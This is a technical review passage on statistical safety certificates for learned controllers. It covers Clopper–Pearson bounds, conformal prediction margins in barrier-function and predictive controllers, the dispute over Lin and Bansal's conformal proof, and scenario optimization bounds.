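Vincent and colleagues describe this equivalence for a requirement fixed in advance. To test whether a controller succeeds with at least a given probability, the engineer can either check whether the relevant ordered score meets the safety constraint, or count failures and compare the Clopper–Pearson bound with the requirement. Both tests give the same answer. In the running example, with a limit of 1% and δ = 0.05, the relevant score is the 996th, which belongs to one of the five collisions, so the controller fails the first test. It also fails the second, because the Clopper–Pearson bound of 1.05% exceeds the limit.

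The two-run example also fits this pattern. The rule with E = 0.9 certifies b ≤ 0.9 unless both runs fail. When b is 0.95, it issues a false certificate in about 10% of draws, which is within the permitted 19%. The engineer's draw of one success and one failure was one of these.

Clopper–Pearson behaves the same way. With two runs and 81% confidence, its upper bound is 0.56 after no failures, 0.9 after one and 1 after two. If b is 0.95, the interval contains b only when both runs fail, and it then extends from 0 to 1. The method that Coppola and Mazo recommend therefore covers b in exactly the same draws, also with a trivial interval. Their example shows that the 81% confidence applies to the rule that gives the interval from 0 to 0.9 after at most one failure and the interval from 0 to 1 after two, not to the fixed interval from 0 to 0.9.

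### Letting the data choose the bound

The rule above requires the engineer to name E in advance, while Lin and Bansal calculate E from the observed number of failures. For each possible limit p, the engineer certifies b ≤ p if P(Bin(N, p) ≤ k) ≤ δ, then reports the smallest limit that passes. Choosing the best result from many tests usually requires a correction, but this procedure does not because the tests are nested. If any limit below b passes, the test for b passes too, and the test for b passes with probability at most δ.

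Infinitely many tests therefore carry no more risk of error than one. Statisticians call this *inverting* a family of tests, and the resulting limit is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is also the number Lin and Bansal report. Their figure of 99.979% for the three cars is a valid 90% confidence bound, although their conformal proof of it is invalid.

Their Beta distribution is useful for the same reason. It is the mirror image of the one that gives the Clopper–Pearson bound, so its lower δ quantile is exactly one minus that bound, or 0.9895 in the running example.

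The safe fraction, however, is a fixed number, so the distribution does not describe how it varies, contrary to the paper's theorem. A Bayesian analysis would produce this distribution only from an odd prior, with density proportional to 1/s, where s is the safe fraction. That prior favours unsafe controllers so strongly that its total probability is infinite. Engineers can use the curve to calculate confidence limits, but should not read it as a probability distribution for b.

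Coppola and Mazo do not rule out that another form of conformal prediction could estimate a failure probability. Inverting the conformal tests does this for binary outcomes, but it only reproduces the Clopper-Pearson bound from 1934, so an engineer gains nothing by using conformal prediction instead of that bound.

### The averaged claim

Step 3 of the proof yields the marginal safety probability (N−k)/(N+1), which is 99.4% in the running example. Lin and Bansal state it as a lower bound averaged over the calibration states, but readers can easily take it for a guaranteed minimum.

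Suppose the true failure probability b is 2% and the engineer tests 100 runs, of which k fail. The claim is that at least (100−k)/101 of runs are safe. This bound is 99.0% with no failures and 98.02% with one, both above the true value of 98%. The chance of zero or one failure is 0.133 + 0.271, so the claim is false in about 40% of such tests.

Adding runs does not help if failures become rarer in proportion. With 1000 runs and b = 0.5%, the claim is false in about 44% of draws.

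The formula (N−k)/(N+1) is still a reasonable *estimate* of the true safe fraction, 1−b, but it has no useful confidence level. Its average over many samples is (1−b)N/(N+1), so it has a small bias towards caution. For the three cars it gives 99.980%, which is close to the valid 90% bound of 99.979% because the sample is so large. In the running example, the estimate corresponds to a failure probability of 0.60%, well below the 95% bound of 1.05%.

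### Using the narrowest escape as a threshold

The conformal proof contains another claim, which is easy to confuse with the valid certificate. Step 4 concerns the runs that score at or below the threshold, which is the score of the narrowest escape in the sample. These are only some of the safe runs, because a future run may avoid a collision by an even smaller distance and so fall outside the prediction set.

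An engineer might well want a guarantee about this smaller set. Suppose the closest that any run in the running example came to an obstacle was 7 centimetres. The engineer would like to state, with 95% confidence, that at most 1.05% of future runs will come closer than that. The Clopper–Pearson argument does not support this statement, because the 7-centimetre threshold came from the data.

Two runs are again enough for a counterexample. Let the scores be continuous, let δ be 0.05, and suppose that a fraction √0.05 = 0.2236 of all runs are safe. The disputed formula makes the following claims about the prediction set:

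- If both runs are safe, the set covers at least 22.36% of future runs. Both runs are safe in 5% of draws. The claim is then always false, because the set leaves out some of the safe runs, which make up only 22.36% in total.
- If exactly one run is safe, the set covers at least 2.53%. This claim is false when the safe run is among the best 2.53% of all runs. The chance of drawing one such run and one failure is 2 × 0.7764 × 0.0253, or 3.9%.
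- If neither run is safe, there is no threshold and nothing to claim.

In total, the formula is wrong in 8.9% of draws, more than the permitted 5%. The bound on b itself is never wrong in this example, because b is 77.64% and the Clopper–Pearson limits are 77.64% after no failures and 97.47% after one.

If about three failures are expected, the claim about the prediction set is wrong in about 8.7% of batches, however many runs each batch contains. This is modestly more than the 5% that a 95% confidence level allows, so the stated level is false.

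### The union-bound repair and its price

Dietrich and colleagues also criticise Lin and Bansal for setting the conformal error rate from the observed number of failures. They repair the claim about the prediction set with a *union bound*, the inequality behind the Bonferroni correction. For each possible failure count k, from 0 to N, they fix the corresponding threshold position in advance and allow its guarantee an error probability of δ/(N+1). All N+1 guarantees then hold together with probability at least 1−δ, so the engineer can use the one that matches the observed count.

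In the running example, this means dividing 0.05 by 1001, which raises the bound from 1.05% to about 2.0%. The engineer can then state that at most 2.0% of future runs will come closer than 7 centimetres.

Considering fewer thresholds tightens the bound. If the engineer decides beforehand to consider only thresholds with 0 to 20 scores above them, δ is divided by 21 and the bound is about 1.5%. If the sample contains more than 20 failures, however, there is no certificate for the successful run that came closest to failing. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the error of the whole observed score distribution at once, also permits any threshold, but it gives a much weaker bound of 4.4%.

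Dietrich and colleagues used a Duffing oscillator, a simple mechanical system with chaotic motion, to measure how much the repair loosens the bound. They estimated the set of states that the system could reach at a given time, then tested the estimate on fresh runs with δ = 10⁻⁹. With 1500 runs, the bound on the fraction of states outside the estimated set averaged 2.26%, and the repaired conformal bound for the adjusted set was 2.80%. With 15,000 runs, the bounds were 0.73% and 0.84%. The relative increase is smaller than in the running example because dividing δ further changes the bound less when δ is already tiny.

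The table gives the possible statements for five failures in 1000 runs, at a nominal confidence of 95%.

| Statement | Bound | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| The controller fails in at most this share of runs | 1.05% | yes |
| At most this share of runs score above the 995th score, a position fixed before testing | 1.05% | yes |
| At most this share of runs score above the narrowest escape seen in testing | 1.05% | no |
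| The same, with the union bound over all possible counts | 2.0% | yes |
| The controller fails in at most (k+1)/(N+1) of runs | 0.60% | no, only an estimate |

In this example the 995th score is the narrowest escape, so the second and third rows refer to the same distance, 7 centimetres. They differ only in when the engineer chose the position. The guarantee must hold over imagined repetitions of the whole test, and an engineer who always uses the narrowest escape would use a different position each time.

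A certificate of failure probability therefore does not need the repair. The repair is needed only when the engineer uses the test results to choose a safety distance and then makes a claim about that distance. Even then, the engineer can often avoid it by fixing the distance before testing. If the clearance that matters is 10 centimetres, for example, the engineer can count every run that comes closer as a failure and use the ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound.

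### Searching for the largest safe set

The certificate so far applies to one candidate safe set. Lin and Bansal calculate it for many levels of the learned value function and look for the largest set that meets a required safety level. Unlike the choice of E, this search compares different sets, each with its own failure probability, so the argument about nested tests does not apply. The search resembles a choice among several controllers, and each additional level adds another chance that a set which is not safe enough will pass by luck.

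The paper makes no correction for this search, but its δ of 10⁻¹⁶ is small enough to allow one. If the engineer lists M levels in advance, the chance that at least one of the M certificates is false is at most M × 10⁻¹⁶. For a thousand levels this is 10⁻¹³, which is still negligible.

Keeping the *total* error probability at 10⁻¹⁶ across a search over many levels also loosens the bound only slightly. With 731 failures in 3,684,118 runs, the upper bound on the unsafe fraction is 0.0265% for a single level, and dividing δ by a thousand to allow for a thousand levels raises it to 0.0272%. With a total δ of 0.1, the same correction raises the bound from 0.0208% to 0.0227%. Without a correction, a search over many levels at δ = 0.1 could easily produce a false certificate.

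Instead of listing the levels, the engineer can draw one large sample, sort its states by learned value, and use the learned value of one of them as the level. Given that level, the sampled states ranked above it are still independent draws from the set above it, so the Clopper–Pearson bound applies to them. There are only N possible choices of level, and for the sample size in the paper, the total error probability is at most 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

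Such a small δ is practical only because simulated runs are easy to generate. Certifying a set as 99.999% safe takes 299,572 failure-free runs at 95% confidence and about twelve times as many with δ = 10⁻¹⁶. If the 1000 runs of the running example came from hardware, reducing δ from 0.05 to 10⁻¹⁶ would raise the bound from 1.05% to about 5.1%. With hardware runs, the engineer would do better to fix a short list of levels and divide an ordinary δ among them.

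A δ of 10⁻¹⁶ also covers only the chance of an unlucky sample. A programming error in the simulator is far more likely, and no choice of δ protects against it.

Lin and Bansal used the search to measure how much they could gain by improving the value function. They simulated the learned controller from many states and retrained the network to predict the resulting distances. Errors that made a state look too dangerous counted a thousandth as much as errors that made it look too safe. They selected the final network on a separate validation set, then searched for the largest set that was at least 99.99% safe with δ = 10⁻¹⁶.

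| Task | Certified volume before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Three cars avoiding collisions | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Rocket landing | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 0 | 0.19 |

These comparisons remain valid despite the objection to the conformal proof, as long as the final certificate uses fresh samples rather than the states used for retraining and validation.

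### Other papers in the dispute

Coppola and Mazo direct the same criticism at two other papers. One, which they say relies on Lin and Bansal's framework, is *Reachability Analysis for Black-Box Dynamical Systems* (2024), by Chilakamarri, Feng and Bansal. Whether the criticism holds depends on which statement the paper takes from that framework. A bound on the failure probability of a fixed safe set is valid if the test runs are fresh, but the averaged claim is not valid.

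The criticism of Vincent and colleagues is weaker. They fix the quantile and the error probability in advance when they bound a quantile of cost, so the objection about a data-dependent ε does not apply to that bound. They bound the failure probability separately, by inverting the binomial distribution, and describe the result as analogous to the one-sided Clopper–Pearson interval. Coppola and Mazo also attribute to them the claim that training-conditional conformal prediction reduces to Clopper–Pearson for binary data, and say the two-run example disproves it. The full family of conformal tests, one for each possible limit on b, does produce the Clopper–Pearson interval, although the example shows that a single prediction set is not one.

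The disputed proof appeared again in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, which Tabbara, Yang and Sibai released in November 2025. The paper certifies a controller that switches between an ordinary policy and a learned safe one. Its first theorem states that, after N runs with k failures, the probability of safety follows a Beta(N−k, k+1) distribution. The proof sets ε = (k+1)/(N+1), as Lin and Bansal did. The paper cites Lin and Bansal but not the objection, which Coppola and Mazo had published nine months earlier in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

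The same correction applies. The controller is fixed before certification, and the starting states are drawn independently from the distribution expected in deployment, so the lower quantile of the Beta curve is a valid confidence limit, but the mean is not. In one of the paper's comparisons, a car overtaking on a simulated highway failed in two of 50 trials. For a certificate based on the same counts, the Beta curve would have a mean of 94.1%, but the engineer could certify a safety probability of only 87.9% with 95% confidence.

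Neither Lin and Bansal nor Vincent and colleagues appear to have published a reply. Coppola and Mazo have not changed their position. Their note is listed as a poster at ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference, with its original abstract, which says that this use of conformal prediction "does not provide valid safety guarantees". This criticism is correct for the averaged claim and for the uncorrected claim about the narrowest escape, but not for the bound on failure probability.

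## Conformal error bounds as safety margins inside a controller

Conformal prediction can help a controller avoid failures, whereas counting failures only gives the failure probability of a finished controller. Many learned controllers depend on a model that predicts where a pedestrian will walk or how the machine will respond to a command. A conformal threshold bounds the likely error in those predictions, and the controller can keep that much extra distance from danger. This use also avoids the dispute over failure probabilities, because prediction error is the kind of quantity that a conformal threshold bounds.

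### From an error bound to a safe run

Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 metre from a pedestrian, and a neural network predicts the pedestrian's position at each time step. The engineer builds the margin as follows:

1. Record N calibration runs. The score of each run is the largest distance, at any time step, between the pedestrian's predicted and actual positions.
2. Take the ordinary conformal threshold of these scores as the error bound C, say 0.4 metres. For a guarantee about this particular calibration set, use the higher training-conditional threshold instead.
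3. Require the robot to stay at least 1.4 metres from the *predicted* position at every step.
4. Suppose the prediction error stays within 0.4 metres for the whole run. The pedestrian is then never closer than 1.4 − 0.4 = 1 metre, so the run is safe. A new run meets this condition with probability at least 1−ε, so it is safe with at least that probability.

Only step 2 involves statistics. Step 4 is geometric and also works for other constraints. Lindemann and colleagues consider any safety measure that changes by at most L for each metre the pedestrian moves, for which the required margin is L × C.

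The size of C depends on how far ahead the robot has to predict. A robot that plans its whole path at the start needs bounds on its predictions for the end of the run, which are usually the least accurate. A robot that replans at every step carries out only the first step of each plan. Lindemann and colleagues prove that it needs bounds only on its next-step predictions, as long as those bounds all hold simultaneously and the planner always finds a plan that satisfies the constraint.

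### Why a bound for one time step does not cover a run

Suppose a run has 50 time steps, and the engineer accepts a 5% chance that the error exceeds its bound at one or more of them. Calibrating each step separately at 5% does not guarantee this. If the errors were independent across steps, all 50 bounds would hold in only 0.95^50, or about 8%, of runs. That share would be 95% if the same runs exceeded every bound, and could be zero if different runs exceeded the bounds at different steps.

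The union bound deals with this by splitting the 5% budget equally over the 50 steps, which allows each step a 0.1% chance of a miss. The chance of at least one miss is then at most 50 × 0.1% = 5%, however the errors are related. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), which presents a controller for a robot that balances on a ball, describes this approach and notes that it requires a larger safety radius at every step.

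The alternative is the score used above, the largest error over the run. If the largest error is within the bound, so are the other 49, and the engineer can spend the whole 5% on a single threshold. This takes far fewer calibration runs:

| For 50 steps and a 5% error budget | Union bound | Largest error over the run |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoverage allowed for each threshold | 0.1% | 5% |
| Minimum runs for the marginal guarantee | 999 | 19 |
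| Minimum runs for the same coverage with 95% confidence | 6,905 | 59 |

The last row uses the exact binomial threshold. The union bound needs so many runs there because it also divides the error probability δ among the 50 steps.

With enough data, the difference in margin depends on how the errors within a run are correlated. For normally distributed errors, the union bound gives a margin of 3.29 standard deviations. The single score gives 3.28 if the errors at each step are independent, but only 1.96 if the error is the same throughout each run. Errors within a run are usually strongly correlated, so the single score tends to give a noticeably smaller margin.

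Lindemann and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated pedestrians, with predictions for 20 steps and a 95% target. They used 596 calibration runs and repeated the experiment 500 times. Average coverage was 99.4% with the union bound and 94.6% with the single score, slightly under the target. Under the union bound, each step could have a miss rate of only 0.25%, so the threshold at every step was the largest of the 596 errors.

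Errors usually grow with the prediction distance, so the last steps determine the single score and the early steps get a margin that is far too wide. Dividing each step's error by a typical error for that step before taking the maximum corrects this. If typical errors grow from 0.1 metres at the first step to 1 metre at the last, a threshold of 1.2 gives margins that grow from 0.12 to 1.2 metres. The typical errors must come from data outside the calibration set. Lindemann and colleagues used 50 additional trajectories, and also a slower method that chooses the scaling to minimise the threshold. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* adopts the optimised scaling instead of the union bound, which it describes as too conservative.

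### Why overlapping windows are not independent samples

An engineer with few runs can cut each one into short windows to get more data points, but these won't be independent. For example, 20 runs of 50 steps contain 820 windows of ten steps, 41 from each run. Neighbouring windows share nine of their ten steps, and all the windows from a run share the same floor, lighting and weather.

Suppose the floor is slippery in 10% of runs, and the model's error is large in every window of those runs. The chance that none of the 20 calibration runs has a slippery floor is 0.9^20, or 12%. When that happens, the calibration data are misleading, because all 820 windows have small errors although the true miss rate is 10%. If the windows were independent, the chance of seeing this with a true miss rate above 5% would be less than one in 10^18.

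The sample size is therefore 20, the number of runs. Longer recordings or a higher sampling rate add windows but not independent runs.

### Barrier functions and conformal robustness

When the uncertainty concerns the machine's own motion, engineers often use a *control barrier function*, a function h of the state that is zero or positive exactly when the state is safe. The controller may choose only commands for which h falls no faster than γh per second, where γ is a fixed positive rate. This limit shrinks to zero as h approaches zero, so h never becomes negative.

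Checking this condition requires a model of the motion, and a learned model has errors. Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, add a conformal margin to the condition and call the result *conformal robustness*. The score is the largest difference over a run between the true rate of change of the state and the model's prediction f̂. With C as the threshold, the controller must choose a command u that satisfies

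∇h(x) · f̂(x, u) + γh(x) ≥ ‖∇h(x)‖ C.

The gradient ∇h measures how h changes with the state x. The right-hand side is the most that an error of size C can reduce the rate of change of h, so if the error stays within C, the true h falls at a rate of at most γh. Then e^(γt)h never decreases, which gives h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt), so a run that starts in the safe set remains in it.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, point out that the error needs to stay within C only along the run. Classical robust control usually assumes a bound for every state and command, which a finite set of runs cannot establish without further assumptions.

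Hsu and Tsukamoto use the same argument for stability, meaning that the machine returns to a target state. They replace h with a *control Lyapunov function* V, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. The controller must make V shrink at a rate c even if the model is wrong by C in the worst direction. Then V(t) ≤ V(0)e^(−ct) throughout the run, with probability at least 1−ε. Both guarantees are marginal and apply only to a finite run.

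A neural network trained as h or V may slightly violate its inequality at some states. Hsu and Tsukamoto use a second calibration set to bound ρ, the largest violation over a run. The error probabilities of the two bounds add up, so two 95% bounds give a 90% guarantee. With these violations, V shrinks only to about ρ/c, so the machine settles near the target instead of converging to it. For a barrier function, h can fall below zero if the run starts close to the boundary, so safety needs a further assumption about the starting state.

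The method was tested on four simulated systems. In one, a car had to stay at least one second behind a slower car for five seconds. The learned model had no term for the quadratic drag on the car. In runs from 30 different starting states, the controller with ε = 0.05 and C = 0.102 kept the required distance, while the same design without a margin did not. The designs without a margin also failed in the other examples, which included a pendulum and a cart-pole. These tests show that the margin matters, but they are too small to check the stated probability.

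*Conformal Contraction for Robust Nonlinear Control with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Wei, Ornik and Tsukamoto, 2025) uses the largest error over a run to bound how far a machine strays from a planned path. This bound defines a tube around the path, and the planner keeps the whole tube clear of obstacles.

### A power-grid controller calibrated on whole scenarios

*Koopman-Corrected DeePC with Conformal Safety Certificates for Transient Frequency Control* (Taghieh and Park, November 2026) applies conformal robustness to a simulated power network with three generators. After a short circuit or the loss of a line, every generator's frequency should stay within 0.5 Hz of its normal value. The controller predicts the frequencies from recorded inputs and outputs and corrects the predictions with a learned linear model. The prediction error is small in quiet operation and much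 larger after a disturbance, so no constant margin suits both.

The margin therefore varies. A recurrent neural network takes the last 15 measurements, about 0.3 seconds of data, and estimates how large the error might be for each generator over the next four steps. Conformal calibration then sets a single factor that multiplies all these estimates. Because the calibration measures how far the real errors exceed the estimates, a badly trained network makes the margin wider but still valid.

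The design works as follows:

1. Simulate 165 scenarios of 3.5 seconds each, most of them short circuits. Split them at random into 66 for training the network, 16 for deciding when to stop training, 41 for calibration and 42 for testing.
2. Score each calibration scenario by its largest ratio of actual to estimated error, over all instants, generators and prediction steps.
3. With ε = 0.05, take the 40th smallest of the 41 scores as the multiplier.
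4. At each instant, look for a command that keeps the predicted frequencies inside the 0.5 Hz band with the margin to spare. If one exists, certify that the next measurement will be inside the band. If the margin is wider than the band, or the controller has to relax the constraint, issue no certificate.

Using one score per scenario also means that when the bound holds for a scenario, it holds at every instant, including those the controller chooses to certify during the run. A bound that held at 95% of instants could fail at exactly the ones the controller chooses.

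The margin held throughout 38 of the 42 test scenarios (90.5%). Taghieh and Park calculate that four or more misses would occur 19% of the time under the guarantee, so this is compatible with the 95% target. In the other four scenarios, the error exceeded the margin only at uncertified instants, and no certificate in the test set was false. The controller certified 47% of instants.

The guarantee is marginal, and 41 scenarios are fewer than the 59 needed for 95% coverage with 95% confidence. If the scenarios were independent draws, the 40th smallest score would cover at least 89% of new scenarios with 95% confidence. But they come mainly from a fixed grid of fault locations, strengths and durations, so the random split makes them exchangeable but not independent.

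Another gap, which Taghieh and Park acknowledge, is that they collected the calibration scenarios with the margin switched off. In extra tests with event types absent from the calibration data, one line failure led to four false certificates in a row. The controller is also too slow for real use, since each decision takes about a second and the network needs one every 19 milliseconds.

### A cruise control that keeps one calibration set

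Lee, Han and Chung (2026), in *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, also published in November 2026, chose a training-conditional guarantee because the car uses the same calibration set throughout the drive. The uncertain quantity is the acceleration of the car in front. The barrier function is

h = 2 × (gap − 20 metres) + speed of the car in front − own speed,

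with speeds in metres per second. At equal speeds, the car must stay at least 20 metres behind. A negative h therefore means that it is following too closely, not that it has crashed.

The acceleration of the car in front and the controller's own command affect h through separate terms, so the engineer can compute, before the drive begins, one bound C on how hard the car in front will brake. A safety filter then uses C to cap the controlled car's acceleration, and leaves the ordinary controller's command unchanged when it is already below the cap.

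The calibration set consists of 10,000 single accelerations, not whole runs. To extend the guarantee from one step to several, Lee and colleagues assume that the accelerations at different steps are independent draws from one distribution. The probability of staying safe for ten steps is then at least the one-step probability raised to the tenth power. They wanted 80% safety over ten steps with 85% confidence, so they needed 97.8% safety at each step. They also divided the 15% error probability by ten.

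The evaluation used 10,000 simulated trials of 1,000 steps, each with a new calibration set. A trial passed if at least 80% of its ten-step windows that began safely remained safe.

| Bound used | Assumed hardest braking of the car in front | Trials that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1.56 m/s² | 52.23% |
| Training-conditional, by Hoeffding's inequality | 2.10 m/s² | 99.97% |
| True worst case, for comparison | 8 m/s² | not reported |

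In the same situation, the training-conditional bound lets the car accelerate 5.90 m/s² more than the worst-case bound does and 0.54 m/s² less than the marginal bound does.

Most of that 0.54 is avoidable. The exact binomial threshold would be about 1.64 m/s². Dividing the error probability by ten is also unnecessary here, because the same threshold applies at every step and is either high enough for all of them or for none. With both changes the bound would be about 1.60 m/s², so the stronger guarantee would add only about 0.04 m/s² to the bound.

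The 52% figure makes an unlucky calibration set look more dangerous than it is. Even with a perfect threshold, coverage measured on a single 1,000-step trial varies by about four percentage points, because each trial contains only about 22 steps on which the other car brakes harder than the bound. Differences between calibration sets change coverage by only about one point. Any method designed for exactly 80% coverage would therefore pass this test about half the time.

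Each step lasts 0.01 seconds, so the certificate's 80% guarantee covers only the next tenth of a second of driving. At 97.8% safety per step, a ten-second trial would almost certainly include a violation. The independence assumption is also unrealistic at this time scale, since a driver who is braking now will still be braking a hundredth of a second later. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover such dependence. Scoring each complete drive would remove the need for this assumption, but the engineer would then have to collect many drives.

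### What the margin certifies

For the robot and the pedestrian, a training-conditional certificate could read: "With 95% confidence, at least 95% of runs under the calibrated conditions stay safe for 50 steps, provided that the robot satisfies the tightened constraint at every step." This certificate does not cover other conditions, steps after the 50th, or runs in which the robot violates the tightened constraint.

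*Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), which adds a safety filter to already trained cruise-control policies, stresses that the command the car carries out must satisfy the constraint, even when the filter finds no acceptable command and falls back on an action such as hard braking. If the fallback breaks the constraint, an accurate error bound does not guarantee safety at that step.

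The deployment runs must also come from the same process as the calibration runs. Adding the margin can violate this condition, because it changes how the machine moves and so can change the errors the margin is supposed to cover.

A planner that compares many possible plans and chooses the one that looks best favours plans whose dangers the model underestimates. The planner in *JEPA-Shield* (2026) puts a conformal tube around each predicted trajectory, but its guarantee covers one exchangeable trajectory, not all the candidates together. Applying the guarantee to the chosen plan requires assuming that the selection has not made the prediction errors unusual.

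If the conditions hold, the true failure rate is usually well below ε, because the proof allows for an error of size C in the worst direction at every moment. Real errors are usually smaller, and they are often harmless, as in the four power-grid scenarios where the margin failed.

Counting failures on fresh runs of the finished controller can therefore give a tighter bound than the margin does. If the scenarios are independent draws, seeing no false certificates in 42 of them gives a Clopper–Pearson upper bound of 6.9% on the share of scenarios with a false certificate, at 95% confidence. The conformal threshold guarantees only 11% at the same confidence. The count also comes from runs with the margin switched on, so it doesn't matter that the calibration scenarios had it switched off. The margin is most useful as part of the controller's design, with the failure count as evidence that the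 design works.

### When a correct margin is too large

A valid error bound can be wider than the space available. If a robot must stay 1.4 metres from a pedestrian's predicted position, it cannot pass a pedestrian walking down the middle of a corridor 2.5 metres wide. *CoCoNav* (2026), on robots that move through crowds, warns that large conformal sets used as strict constraints can leave the planner without a solution.

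In the power-grid study, a constant margin calibrated in the same way as the learned one reached 1.42 Hz in a band of 0.5 Hz. It covered all 42 test scenarios but never certified any instant. The learned margin had a median of 0.45 Hz, small enough to be useful. Reports of coverage should therefore always include the share of time in which the controller could satisfy the tightened constraint.

A plan that satisfies the constraint now can lead to a position from which no later plan can satisfy it. Ordinary predictive controllers avoid this by restricting where each plan can end. Lindemann and colleagues explain that this is hard when the constraint depends on predictions the robot has not yet made, and they describe a full solution as an open problem. A common workaround lets the controller relax the constraint at a heavy penalty. This keeps the robot running, but the safety proof doesn't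 apply while the constraint is relaxed.

Relaxing the constraint can lead to more violations. In the power-grid tests, frequencies left the band 313 times with the corrected prediction and no margin, and 356 times with the learned margin. During a severe disturbance, the margin often fitted inside the band for only some of the generators, and even for those generators the controller couldn't satisfy the tightened constraint. All three generators shared one relaxation term, so relaxing the constraint for one also loosened it for the generators that were swinging most. None of the additional violations followed a certificate, so the guarantee still held even though the network spent more time outside its limits.

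## Scenario optimization and PAC-Bayes: training and certifying on the same data

Counting failures or setting a conformal threshold requires runs that were not used for design, which is a problem when data are scarce. A team with 200 recorded wind histories for a drone might have to leave half of them out of the design. Scenario optimization and PAC-Bayes theory let the team design with all the data and still bound how often the result will fail under new conditions. With both methods, the bound is looser the more the design could adapt to the data.

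Each data point for these methods is a *scenario*, one draw of the external conditions, such as a starting state and a wind record. Finished runs cannot serve as the data because a run changes whenever the controller does. The engineer must be able to run any candidate controller in each scenario, usually in simulation. If the simulator can also generate new scenarios, fresh runs are easy to produce and there is little reason to certify on the design data. These methods matter when the scenarios are collected from the real world and limited in number, like recorded disturbances, scanned rooms or objects to grasp.

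### Designing against sampled constraints

In scenario optimization, the engineer chooses d numbers, written as a vector x, to solve

minimise c·x, subject to x ∈ X₁, x ∈ X₂, …, x ∈ X_N.

Here c·x is the cost and X_i is the set of designs that work under scenario i. The classical theory requires each X_i to be convex, meaning any weighted average of two designs that work under scenario i also works under it. The *violation probability* is the chance that the chosen design does not work under a new scenario. If "work" means that the run is safe, this is the failure probability b.

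The robot keeps an extra margin of distance from a pedestrian to allow for prediction errors. The engineer has 1000 recorded walks and wants the smallest margin that covers every error in them. A one-parameter design uses the same margin everywhere, while a ten-parameter design varies it with walking speed, as a weighted sum of ten fixed curves. In the second design, the engineer picks the weights that cover every error with the smallest average margin. Both problems are convex because each recorded error puts a linear constraint on the parameters.

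Most of the walks have no effect on the answer. A scenario is a *support constraint* if removing it changes the solution, and a convex problem with d variables has at most d of these. This explains why the number of parameters enters the bound:

1. Add a new scenario to the N that the engineer used, and imagine solving the problem with all N+1.
2. If the new scenario breaks the original design, the enlarged problem must have a different solution. The new scenario is therefore one of its support constraints.
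3. At most d of the N+1 scenarios are support constraints, and exchangeability makes each scenario equally likely to be one.

The violation probability is therefore at most d/(N+1) on average over data sets. For the data set in hand, Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, prove that with independent scenarios the violation probability exceeds E with probability at most

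P(Bin(N, E) ≤ d−1).

This is an equality for *fully supported* problems, which have exactly d support constraints with probability 1. The Clopper–Pearson bound uses the same formula, with the number of failures in place of d−1. With 1000 walks and 95% confidence, the certified violation probability is 0.30% for the one-parameter margin and 1.57% for the ten-parameter margin. A fresh test of 1000 walks with nine failures would also give 1.57%, although the ten-parameter margin covers every recorded error.

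Splitting the walks in half would do worse here. If ten walks determine the ten-parameter margin, a margin fitted to 500 walks fails on about 10/501, or 2.0%, of new walks. The engineer would then expect about ten failures among the other 500, which would give a Clopper–Pearson bound of 3.4%. Fitting the margin to all 1000 walks lowers the failure rate to about 1.0%, and the certificate is less than half as large.

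The theorem also shows that raising the confidence level requires relatively few extra scenarios. For ten parameters, certifying a violation probability of at most 1% takes about 1,570 scenarios at 95% confidence and 2,942 at 99.999%. An earlier bound required 8,675 for the higher confidence.

### Discarding some of the scenarios

A single strange walk can force a wide margin on every run. Campi and Garatti (2010), in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*, therefore let the engineer discard r of the N scenarios and solve the problem with the rest. The engineer fixes r in advance but may choose the scenarios by any rule, as long as the final design violates all of those removed. The violation probability then exceeds E with probability at most

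C(r+d−1, r) × P(Bin(N, E) ≤ r+d−1),

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n.

In the binomial part, each discarded scenario counts as one more parameter. The factor in front accounts for the freedom to choose which scenarios to discard. It equals 1 for a single parameter, but 92,378 for ten parameters and ten discarded scenarios.

A restricted rule for discarding constraints avoids this factor. Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos (2020), in *On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints*, analyse a scheme that solves the problem, removes all d support constraints, and solves it again, repeating as needed. For fully supported problems, only the binomial part of the bound remains. The table gives the certified violation probability for 1000 scenarios at 95% confidence.

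| Design | Keep all scenarios | Discard 10 by any rule | Discard 10 in batches of d |
|---|---|---|---|
| One parameter | 0.30% | 1.69% | 1.69% |
| Ten parameters | 1.57% | 4.90% | 2.78% |

Discarding points raises the bound on the violation probability, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much the design improves. Campi and Garatti fitted a cubic curve to 2000 points and looked for the narrowest strip around it that contained them all, a problem with five variables. The strip had a width of 6.08 and a certified upper bound of 1.7% on the violation probability. After they removed 50 points, one at a time, the width was 2.84 and the bound was 6.8%. With 90 points removed, the width was 2.06 and the bound was 9.7%.

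Ten values of r were examined, each with an error probability of 10⁻¹⁰, so all ten bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − 10⁻⁹. An engineer can therefore look at all ten before choosing a compromise.

### A conformal threshold is a one-variable scenario problem

Suppose the only design variable is a threshold q, and the engineer wants the smallest q such that at least N−r of the N scores are at most q. This q is the (N−r)-th smallest score, which is a conformal threshold. With d = 1, the discarding theorem gives P(Bin(N, E) ≤ r), which is the δ in Vovk's theorem.

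O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, work out this connection for both the marginal and the training-conditional guarantee. Their training-conditional theorem uses the same number for the significance level and the tolerated miscoverage. With 1000 runs and that number set to 5%, the confidence is only 52%. Using a remark after the theorem, an engineer can choose r and E separately, as a certificate requires. They also object to the data-dependent discard count in Lin and Bansal's earlier equivalence proof.

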